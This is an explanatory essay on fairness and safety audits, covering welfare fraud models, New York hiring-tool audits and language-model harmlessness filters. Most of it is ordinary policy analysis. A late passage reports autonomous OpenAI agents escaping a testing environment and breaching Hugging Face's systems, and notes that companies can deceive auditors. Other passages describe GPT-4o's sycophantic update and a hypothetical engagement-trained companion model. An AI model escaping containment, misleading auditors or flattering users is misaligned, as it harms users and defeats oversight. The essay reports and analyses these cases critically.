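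The city then used the bias analysis to argue for going ahead. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, lists as the first advantage that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city also argued that the model would be more accurate and lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, told reporters, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." At this stage, the fairness test helped persuade officials to try the model on real applicants, which is the effect critics of such tests fear.

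### The live pilot

The pilot took place in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The results were poor:

- The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer.
- It was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.
- It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men.
- It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, reversing the original bias.
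- It was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which Lighthouse Reports discovered and the city had not checked.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the first problem by raising the cut-off of 0.56. The training data contained far too many suspicious cases, so the model overestimated how common they were. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

Some of the gap may have been due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men. That is a gap of 22 per cent, but an unbiased model would produce one at least that large about one time in eight. A pilot of this size could therefore not have shown that Smart Check was fair, and de Koning admitted that the city could not "definitely" say that it wasn't discriminating. Accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications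 in parallel. The Pulitzer Center says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced them, which would have left the city with no human decisions from the same months for comparison.

The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social policy, told the city council in November 2023 that he was stopping the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

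This is good evidence against the claim that fairness testing always protects the system it measures. The model's poor accuracy gave the city another reason to stop, so it might have stopped even without the bias results. But the over-flagging looked fixable, the staff wanted to continue, and Groot Wassink told the council that the reason for stopping was bias. The childcare scandal had made any sign of discrimination politically dangerous, and a city with a different history might have given the team its 12 months.

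### The recipients' council

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, had also asked the city to stop more than a year before the pilot. City employees first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. Its members persuaded them to use fewer variables and to leave out age, but they remained opposed and stopped taking part after about six months. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. They argued that using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

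The city did not run its first bias test until May 2022, so the council can't have been reacting to the error gap, although Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said afterwards that the risk of a discriminatory computer system was "precisely one of the reasons" for its opposition. But the argument about proportionality would apply even to a model with no error gap. If the city investigates 7 in every 100 applicants and finds nothing wrong in more than half of those cases, it investigates about four people needlessly, and equalizing error rates across groups changes who those four are.

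Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They were more worried about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the requirement that recipients document every change in their circumstances, and the city's distrust of them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model could use much of the same data for a different objective.

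De Zwart also questioned whether a city may use past behaviour to judge future behaviour that it can't predict. This objection seems weaker here than against jailing people on a forecast, because Smart Check was supposed to find mistakes in applications people had already submitted. A tax office does something similar when it chooses which returns to check. The council's question of whether the search was worth its burden on everyone else is harder to answer.

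It also resembles a question that Dutch judges ask. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains that a policy that looks neutral but particularly affects a protected group is unlawful unless the government can justify it. The aim must be legitimate, and the means suitable, proportionate and the least intrusive way to achieve it. Weerts concludes that fairness metrics can never replace this assessment. But the government has to justify a policy under this test only if it disadvantages such a group. A city that closed every gap between groups would no longer have to defend its aim under discrimination law, although other laws might still require it to.

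The city's own account of the consultation leaves out the disagreement. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, a page on the municipal research site openresearch.amsterdam, presents Smart Check as an example of citizen participation and credits the council with "valuable input". It mentions that the city discontinued the algorithm, but not that the council had asked it to. In early 2024 the city announced that it had abolished the council because an evaluation found that this form of consultation wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The notice doesn't connect the decision with Smart Check.

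Better procedures may not remove recipients' opposition. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* uses Smart Check to introduce a study of benefit recipients' attitudes to AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal slightly increased their trust, but they still rejected the use of AI.

### "Caseworkers are biased too"

Supporters of Smart Check had good reason to reply that caseworkers were biased too. While developing the model, the city had tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. Ending the pilot meant returning to the caseworkers' process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision", since many of de Zwart's criticisms apply to caseworkers as well. Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system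 discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

Stopping a biased model doesn't make the alternative fair. A model that spread mistakes more evenly would be an improvement if Amsterdam were going to investigate the same number of people either way. But the pilot model led to more investigations, and its errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers' errors had.

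Amsterdam can also change how many people it investigates. Until 2007 the city visited the home of every applicant, and it later chose to investigate far fewer. A city spokesperson said that national law "obliges municipalities to punish". The law therefore limits what Amsterdam can do about the consequences of a mistake, but it does not require caseworkers to flag 7 per cent of people rather than 4.

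Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to councillors, set out what the city would do instead. The city said it could not prevent bias entirely, because everyone has some. It planned a trial in which investigators would check some people at random as well as those who aroused suspicion. The random checks would provide data on people whom no one had suspected, which the data behind Smart Check lacked. The city could then estimate how common mistakes are in each group and compare that with whom its staff choose to investigate. But random checks also mean investigating more people without any reason to suspect them, which is the burden the council complained about.

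In the same letter, the city promised lower fines, shorter repayment periods for debts people had run up unintentionally, and an end to calling people fraudsters over small mistakes. These changes help everyone the city catches in an error, regardless of their nationality or how they were selected. They probably come closer to what the council wanted than reweighting did, and the city could have made them without a model.

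The city had still not settled when it may profile its residents. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start. She worried that officials would move on without debating what kind of profiling they considered justified. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but also that it was perhaps "not yet" the time to do so. If a future model passes its bias tests, Groot Wassink's stated reason for stopping Smart Check will no longer apply, and the city will have to answer the Participation Council's objection.

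### The British models

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also found disparities in a fraud model but kept using it. The model flagged requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to check. In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on an internal fairness analysis from that February, which the department had released after a freedom of information request. The analysis found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" linked to claimants' age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department blacked out the details of which groups the model selected too often. It had not yet analysed race, sex or religion, among other characteristics.

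Officials still considered it "reasonable and proportionate" to continue. A few months after the analysis, the department told the public that the system raised no immediate concerns of discrimination, partly because a member of staff made the final decision on each claim.

An organization can reasonably keep a system that shows a small disparity if the system does enough good that stopping it could be worse, and the law allows for such justifications. Human review may prevent the department from wrongly refusing a claim, but only after the claimant has gone through the check. Amsterdam's staff also made the final decisions, yet the city counted each needless investigation as a harm. Because the department withheld the details, outsiders couldn't judge whether the disparity was small.

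In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims had been referred for investigation by AI or machine-learning models each year since 2023, and what the results were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures for any group, but listed its anti-fraud measures, including a commitment to save £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31 and an expansion of Targeted Case Reviews.

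A Targeted Case Review checks whether a claimant is receiving the right amount of Universal Credit. According to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, the department may have identified the case as at risk of overpayment, underpayment or fraud. Four weeks after the parliamentary answer, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to choose claims for these reviews. The department said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

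The October answer and the November test are compatible, because a review is not a fraud investigation and staff handle each case before any referral. But the distinction may matter little to a claimant who has to prove that a claim is correct, and asking only about referrals for fraud investigation leaves out the reviews. The department also needs to state the new model's purpose more clearly than its savings target does. A review can reveal that a claimant is underpaid, but correcting this costs the department money. If the department trains or judges the model by how much money it saves, the model will tend to pass over underpaid claimants, and it could do so equally in every group.

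The scale is also very different from Amsterdam's. *Millions Reviewed* is the title of York Law School's September 2026 report on these reviews. If the department reviewed a million claims and half were correct, 500,000 people would have been checked unnecessarily. MPs therefore need the number of unnecessary checks as well as the comparison between groups that Spencer asked for.

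## Reading a bias audit

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested its own fraud model and blacked out the most important results. A bias audit should be more trustworthy, because an outside firm does the testing and the public can usually read a summary. New York City has required such audits for some hiring software since July 2023. Researchers have collected more than a hundred of them, so we can compare what the audits measure with what companies claim based on them.

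### Comfort and compliance

Scholars criticized auditing long before anyone audited an algorithm. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described how audits, which he called "rituals of verification", spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local councils. Inspecting an organization's work is expensive, so auditors tend to check whether it has a system for controlling that work. A hospital's auditors might read its complaints procedure without observing how it treats patients. Organizations then rearrange their records to suit the auditor, and the audit reassures managers, ministers and the public. When a scandal shows that this reassurance was misplaced, the usual response is to order more audits.

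This is an interpretation rather than a measurement, and people can be right to feel reassured, as when a competent engineer has inspected a lift. The sociologist Lauren Edelman had firmer evidence from employment discrimination, the field where bias audits later appeared. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination at work but were vague about what employers had to do. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and training, some of which did little to change who got hired or promoted. Edelman called such measures symbolic compliance.

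Edelman and colleagues read about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 to see how judges treated these measures. At first judges only mentioned them. Later they treated the measures as relevant to whether an employer had discriminated, and increasingly took the existence of a policy as evidence of compliance without asking whether it worked. Judges were more likely to do this when the plaintiff had little power. Unlike a written policy, a bias audit contains numbers that other people can check if they know how the auditor arrived at them.

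### What New York requires

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may not screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These duties fall on the employer, even though most employers get their tools from a vendor. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

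The arithmetic is in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share of the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 24/30 = 0.80. The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

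The number 0.80 comes from the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission generally treats a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group enough to deserve investigation. New York's law sets no minimum. In one of the city's worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". A quarter of Asian women score above the median, compared with three quarters of Hispanic men, so the ratio is 0.33. Other discrimination laws still apply, but under this one the employer may keep using the tool as long as it posts the ratio, without explaining what culture fit is or why the job needs it.

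The ratio can also look good when a tool rejects few people. A tool that selects 95 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women has an impact ratio of 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, although it rejects women four times as often as men.

### A tool that selects at random

An employer buys a hiring tool to find people who will do the job well. The law doesn't require anyone to check the tool's validity, meaning whether it does this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that an auditor may examine other features of the tool, but the rules require no assessment beyond the ratios.

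Suppose a vendor sells a tool that ignores applications and selects 30 per cent of people at random. It would select close to 3,000 men from a pool of 10,000 and close to 3,000 women from a pool of the same size, so the impact ratio would almost always be above 0.95. With more applicants, the ratio would get closer to 1.0, the best possible score. A tool that selected everyone born on an even-numbered day of the month would probably score about as well.

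Chance matters more in small groups. The culture-fit example includes only 12 Asian women, and a coin toss would often produce ratios below 0.8 for groups that small. So a random tool scores nearly 1.0 only when there are many applicants, and a low ratio for a very small group isn't good evidence of bias.

Federal guidelines require evidence of validity only for selection methods that have an adverse impact, so an employer whose random tool scores 1.0 doesn't have to show that the tool is useful. Weerts described a similar gap in Dutch discrimination law, which may never require a city to justify its policy if it treats groups equally.

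Some New York audits resemble this example. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. The rules let auditors use test data when an employer doesn't have enough real data, and 16 per cent of the audits relied on it. In some cases the auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. An audit of random scores will tend to find little bias however the real tool behaves.

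### Who publishes an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined how many employers complied. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, each spending up to half an hour per employer. Together they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool.

The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies could buy the same software and correctly disagree about whether they need an audit, and outsiders can't see how much weight either gives it. Of 26 firms that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell from a missing audit whether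 the employer needed one.

Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits that researchers found were below 0.8. These audits may not be typical, because several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Posting a low ratio could help someone sue the employer, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the maximum fine for not posting, which is about $547,500 a year.

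Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results are compatible, partly because an audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. Whether a tool passed therefore depends heavily on what people mean by passing. Missing data makes the results harder to interpret, since 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If all of those applicants in each audit had belonged to one group, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If they resembled the other applicants, which is more realistic, the share falls to 28 per cent.

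The city hardly enforced even the duty to publish. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, city officials had looked at 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the department responsible. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve, but employers would still only have to publish ratios to comply fully.

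### Audits as advertising

In January 2021 HireVue, whose software scores video interviews and other tests, announced that an outside audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The auditor was a firm founded by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for criticizing harmful algorithms. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and wrote in *Fast Company* that it didn't support such a broad conclusion. The audit had covered one use of the software, a test for candidates early in their careers, and had not examined the facial analysis that critics had attacked the company for.

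The vendor pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games, paid for a study by academic researchers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the researchers inspected seven of the company's models and found that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The company could then cite the study as outside support for its claim that it removes bias from its models. The finding was about how pymetrics trained the models, so it couldn't show that people who do well at the games do well at the job.

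Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit under New York's law had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers couldn't find a published audit in which it had failed a tool. The law doesn't define a pass, so auditors can set their own criteria.

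### Tools that pass only on average

The Stanford-led study by Bommasani and colleagues is the best evidence of what a good overall score can hide. They obtained pymetrics's records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played games designed to measure traits such as planning ability, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the relevant role from people chosen at random from its own database. The target variable was therefore resemblance to the client's current employees.

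Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest ratio of any group's rate to the white rate was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. This result agreed with an earlier analysis by pymetrics's own researchers.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately, as federal guidelines on discrimination do. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to analyse, 10.6 per cent had an impact ratio below 0.8 and a difference too large to attribute to chance. About a quarter of all applications by Black people went to those positions. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures were 5.3 per cent of positions and 14.7 per cent of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as each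 position's most favoured group, 11,513 more applications by Black people and 29,320 by Asian people would have gone forward.

In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), co-author Sarah Bana explains how this can happen with the example of a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. With invented numbers:

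| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 700 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.71 for white applicants |
| Finance job | 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.60 for Black applicants |
| Both jobs | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.00 for both |

New York's rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and such an audit would produce only the last row. The pymetrics data show that a pooled audit could miss discrimination, but they predate enforcement of the law, so they don't show that any particular New York audit did. The study is also limited because it covers one vendor and about 60 per cent of applicants hadn't stated their race.

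Auditing each position would be an improvement, but it wouldn't test whether the model has the right target. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well the recommended people would have done the job, so they couldn't judge whether resembling current staff is a good reason to interview someone. If an employer's staff got their jobs through favouritism, a model could learn to recommend similar people, and could recommend them at equal rates in every racial group.

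The study also found a harm that impact ratios don't measure. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the models' decisions were independent. By contrast, in an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large firms, repeated rejections were about as common as would be expected by chance. Some of the applicants pymetrics rejected may have been unsuitable for all ten jobs. But when many employers use the same vendor, one poor performance at the games can lead many of them to reject the same person, and this could happen equally often in every group.

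### A stricter standard for DNA software

New York's rules require unusually little, so an obvious remedy is a more demanding standard. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines one for software that American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. When a sample from a crime scene contains DNA from several people, the software estimates how strongly the sample points to a suspect. The standard, ASB 018, requires each laboratory to test the software before using it in cases. It was supposed to make laboratories establish the software's limits, so that nobody would rely on it for kinds of samples on which it hadn't been shown to work.

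Jin and colleagues read five audits, more than 280 pages in all, and concluded that every one could count as compliant with the standard, yet all five fell short of what it was meant to achieve. For example, the standard was meant to test the software together with the analyst, who has to tell it how many people's DNA is in the sample. Two laboratories gave the software the true number instead of an analyst's estimate. That probably made their results look better than they would in real casework, because analysts at another laboratory had underestimated the number in 25 of 40 samples that contained DNA from five people. The reports also avoided describing errors as failures, and they didn't set the limits that the exercise was meant to establish.

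The finding is about what the standard permits. Jin and colleagues deliberately read its vague requirements as permissively as they could, and an official inspector might be stricter. Three of the audits were older than the standard, and only one report claimed to comply with it. Still, in one federal case a judge treated the software's compliance with this and other standards as a reason to admit its results, much as the judges Edelman studied had counted company policies in employers' favour.

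In two federal cases, other judges used audits to exclude the software's results because the samples went beyond the range the laboratory had tested. An audit protected defendants in those cases because it specified the tested range and a judge had the power to exclude results outside it.

### Audits that changed something

Many critics think such cases are exceptions. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* calls audits "legitimation theater", in which a company gets legal protection and a reason to ignore complaints while the system stays in use. The post states the view clearly but is a poor source on the cases it cites. It says the health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted deaths, when it predicted costs. It also leaves out the best counterexample to its view in that case, which is that the manufacturer worked with the researchers on a new target that greatly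 reduced the racial disparity.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. It found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, still had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. That comparison is fairly convincing evidence that the audit caused the improvement.

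Whether the improvement was good for darker-skinned women depends on how people use the software. More accurate face analysis can also make surveillance more effective, the worry that *POTs* raised about systems that recognize everyone equally well. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Audits had helped make the technology controversial, although the protests after George Floyd's murder probably explain the timing.

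Even New York's weak law seems to have changed one employer's behaviour. The employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. A single survey response isn't much evidence, but it suggests that the trouble of getting an audit can make a company reconsider whether it needs the tool.

*From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), by the legal scholar Elettra Bietti, warns against dismissing all such work. Ethics washing is a company's use of ethical language, advisers or reviews to improve its image or avoid regulation. Ethics bashing is the opposite mistake of treating all ethical work on technology as a cover for corporate interests. Bietti argues that both reduce ethics to a tool for some other purpose, when people can also use moral reasoning to examine purposes, including a company's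 own. This seems right, and critics of harmful objectives have a particular reason to accept it, since they need moral arguments to explain what is wrong with an objective.

### Four questions to ask

A reader who wants to know how much an audit proves can start with four questions:

1. Who paid for the audit, and could they prevent its publication?
2. What was in scope?
3. Did anyone test whether the system achieves its purpose, and whether the purpose is acceptable?
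4. What would have happened if the system had failed?

An audit can be accurate even if the company under audit paid for it. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and New York's rules disqualify bias auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But an employer can still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency. It can also withhold a bad result, which skews the published audits as a group even if each one is accurate.

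An audit's scope should include the version of the system, the source of the data and the people who use the results. Some audits leave out the users' judgements. Two of the five DNA audits, for example, left out users' judgements of how many people's DNA was in a sample. The reader should then find out what difference those judgements make in practice. If an audit pools several jobs or employers, an average may hide biases in opposite directions.

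The third question has two parts because a tool can be valid and still have a bad purpose. A hiring test might accurately predict which workers will tolerate unpaid overtime. Validity studies would support this test, and equal selection rates would show only that it found such workers in every group. Judging the purpose requires a different method, such as Ragnedda and Ruiu's power test or a comparison with not using the system.

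The last question is whether institutions outside the audit will act on its findings. Gansky and McDonald (2022) argue in *CounterFAccTual* that fairness researchers often write as if courts and regulators were ready to correct whatever their documentation reveals, when those bodies are overstretched or influenced by the industries they oversee. This is too pessimistic about the judges who excluded DNA evidence, but it describes New York's hiring law well. A low ratio triggers no action under that law, which leaves only the threat of a discrimination case. That threat may be weakening, because a 2025 executive order put the federal law on adverse impact under review.

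### Outside auditors for six AI companies

The same questions apply to auditors who look for dangers other than bias. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

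The companies will hire the auditors themselves. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the first contracts may determine what the auditors examine before those standards exist. If the auditors mainly check internal controls, they will be doing what Power described. They could confirm that a company follows its safety procedures without judging whether the procedures are adequate or whether the company should build the system at all.

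A recent investigation at OpenAI shows how narrow the scope can be. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

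Goyal and colleagues also ran experiments on what auditors need. Extra data and computing power helped more than access to a model's inner workings in estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions. This helps bias audits because a company can supply data without revealing trade secrets. But companies can deceive auditors, and access to the inner workings mattered more for detecting manipulation. An auditor whose contract allows only a few queries to a finished model may therefore measure a fairness gap reasonably well and still miss a more serious problem.

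It is least clear what would happen if one of the six companies failed its audit. The commitments are voluntary, and existing law may not fill the gap. The Hugging Face breach didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's law on advanced AI, which defines reportable incidents very narrowly. A company could make its audit more meaningful by stating beforehand which findings would lead it to delay or withdraw a model, and by giving the auditor the right to publish those findings.

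## Harmlessness filters on language models

The AI companies that are hiring outside auditors already train their own language models to avoid harmful replies. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each reply a score r that predicts the raters' choices. In the standard version,

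P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a reply that leads by 2 points wins about 88 per cent of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often. The harm score that Dai and colleagues limited came from a second model of this kind.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers also use AI models as raters and give them written principles to apply. Anthropic writes that its constitution plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. Some developers add classifiers, separate models that read the user's message or the reply and can intervene. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, such safeguards route certain requests about cybersecurity or biology to a different model.

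Raters and classifiers mostly judge a single reply or conversation, while the company that builds a product on the model (the operator) pursues its objective across millions of conversations.

### A companion app that passes every check

Suppose a company sells a companion app to a million people. It starts with a model that has a good harmlessness filter, then trains it further, using time spent in the app as the reward. The new model picks up small habits. It ends most replies with a question, and when a user says they are going to bed, it wishes them good night and asks how the phone call with their sister went. The figures below are invented.

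| Average per user | Old model | New model | Does the company track it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app per day | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | Yes |
| Replies per day | 120 | 180 | Yes |
| Replies the filter blocks | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Spending per month | $5 | $6 | Yes, as revenue |
| Sleep per night | 420 minutes | 402 minutes | No |
| Time with friends and family per day | 90 minutes | 80 minutes | No |

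Together, the users now sleep 300,000 fewer hours every night. Each user loses 18 minutes, spread over 180 replies, which is six seconds per reply. No sensible rater would mark a friendly question as harmful because it reduces someone's sleep by six seconds, so the filter can work as designed and still miss the whole loss.

Limiting the average harm of a reply, as Dai and colleagues did, doesn't help here. If each reply takes six seconds from a user's sleep, the average harm is six seconds whether the user gets 20 replies a day or 2,000. The company would have to limit the total for each person, which is the number of replies multiplied by the harm per reply. It would also have to find out how much people sleep, which usually isn't in the text.

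A filter that covered whole conversations might do somewhat better, since it could detect that the model answers nearly every goodbye with another question, but it would still have no information about the friend the user didn't call.

The total effect could also be good. Someone with nobody to talk to may gain more from an extra half hour of conversation than they lose in sleep, and the time itself isn't a harm. The company could find out by randomly assigning users to the old or new model and asking them a month later about their sleep, money and friends. Technology companies run comparisons like this all the time, but they usually measure which version people use more or say they prefer.

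### Where the parallel with fairness metrics breaks

Like a lender that exploits every group equally, the companion app meets its constraint and does harm within it. But unlike a fairness metric, a harmlessness filter can directly reduce the amount of harm. If a model would have given 1,000 people useful help with poisoning someone, a filter that stops 900 of those replies leaves only 100, whoever the intended victims are. The welfare office in the earlier example could close its gap by accusing more honest people, but a developer can't satisfy a filter by producing more of the replies it blocks.

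A filter can also block some harmful objectives entirely, whereas an equal error rate would not have stopped the slurry company. If a business wanted a model to write extortion letters, each letter would be harmful on its own, so a good filter would leave the business with no product.

The parallel with fairness metrics is strongest when each output is harmless by itself and the harm comes from combining the outputs or from how the operator uses them. For example, a filter might let a model summarize one person's messages because this is an ordinary office task. The same filter might pass every summary when the model does this for everyone in a city on behalf of the police, which is mass surveillance.

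As with the welfare office's larger programme, though, a filter that lowers the rate of dangerous replies can still increase their total number if it helps the company win many more customers.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

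As far as OpenAI could tell, the cause was a change in what the training rewarded. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

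The update went through the usual checks first:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, with some tests of questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

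None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI launched the model because its test results were good, despite a few testers' unease. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

The case shows that a model can pass a developer's safety tests while its training rewards something bad for users. It is weaker evidence for the problem in the companion app. OpenAI had the ordinary aim of pleasing its users, and nobody measured what the update did to them. Flattery also shows up in single replies, so a test of single replies could have caught it if OpenAI had required one. OpenAI said it was adding such a test and would block future launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers look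 good.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes a problem closer to the companion app's. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about a reply when they read it. A person who leaves a job after weeks of encouragement may feel differently months later, but the rating doesn't record that change.

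The update passed the tests but still drew public criticism and lasted only a few days. The tests did persuade OpenAI's own managers. In Amsterdam, a good bias analysis similarly helped convince officials to try Smart Check on real applicants.

### A trial of chatbot use and loneliness

To find out what a chatbot does to people, researchers have to measure the people as well as the text. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, then measured loneliness, time spent with other people,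 emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

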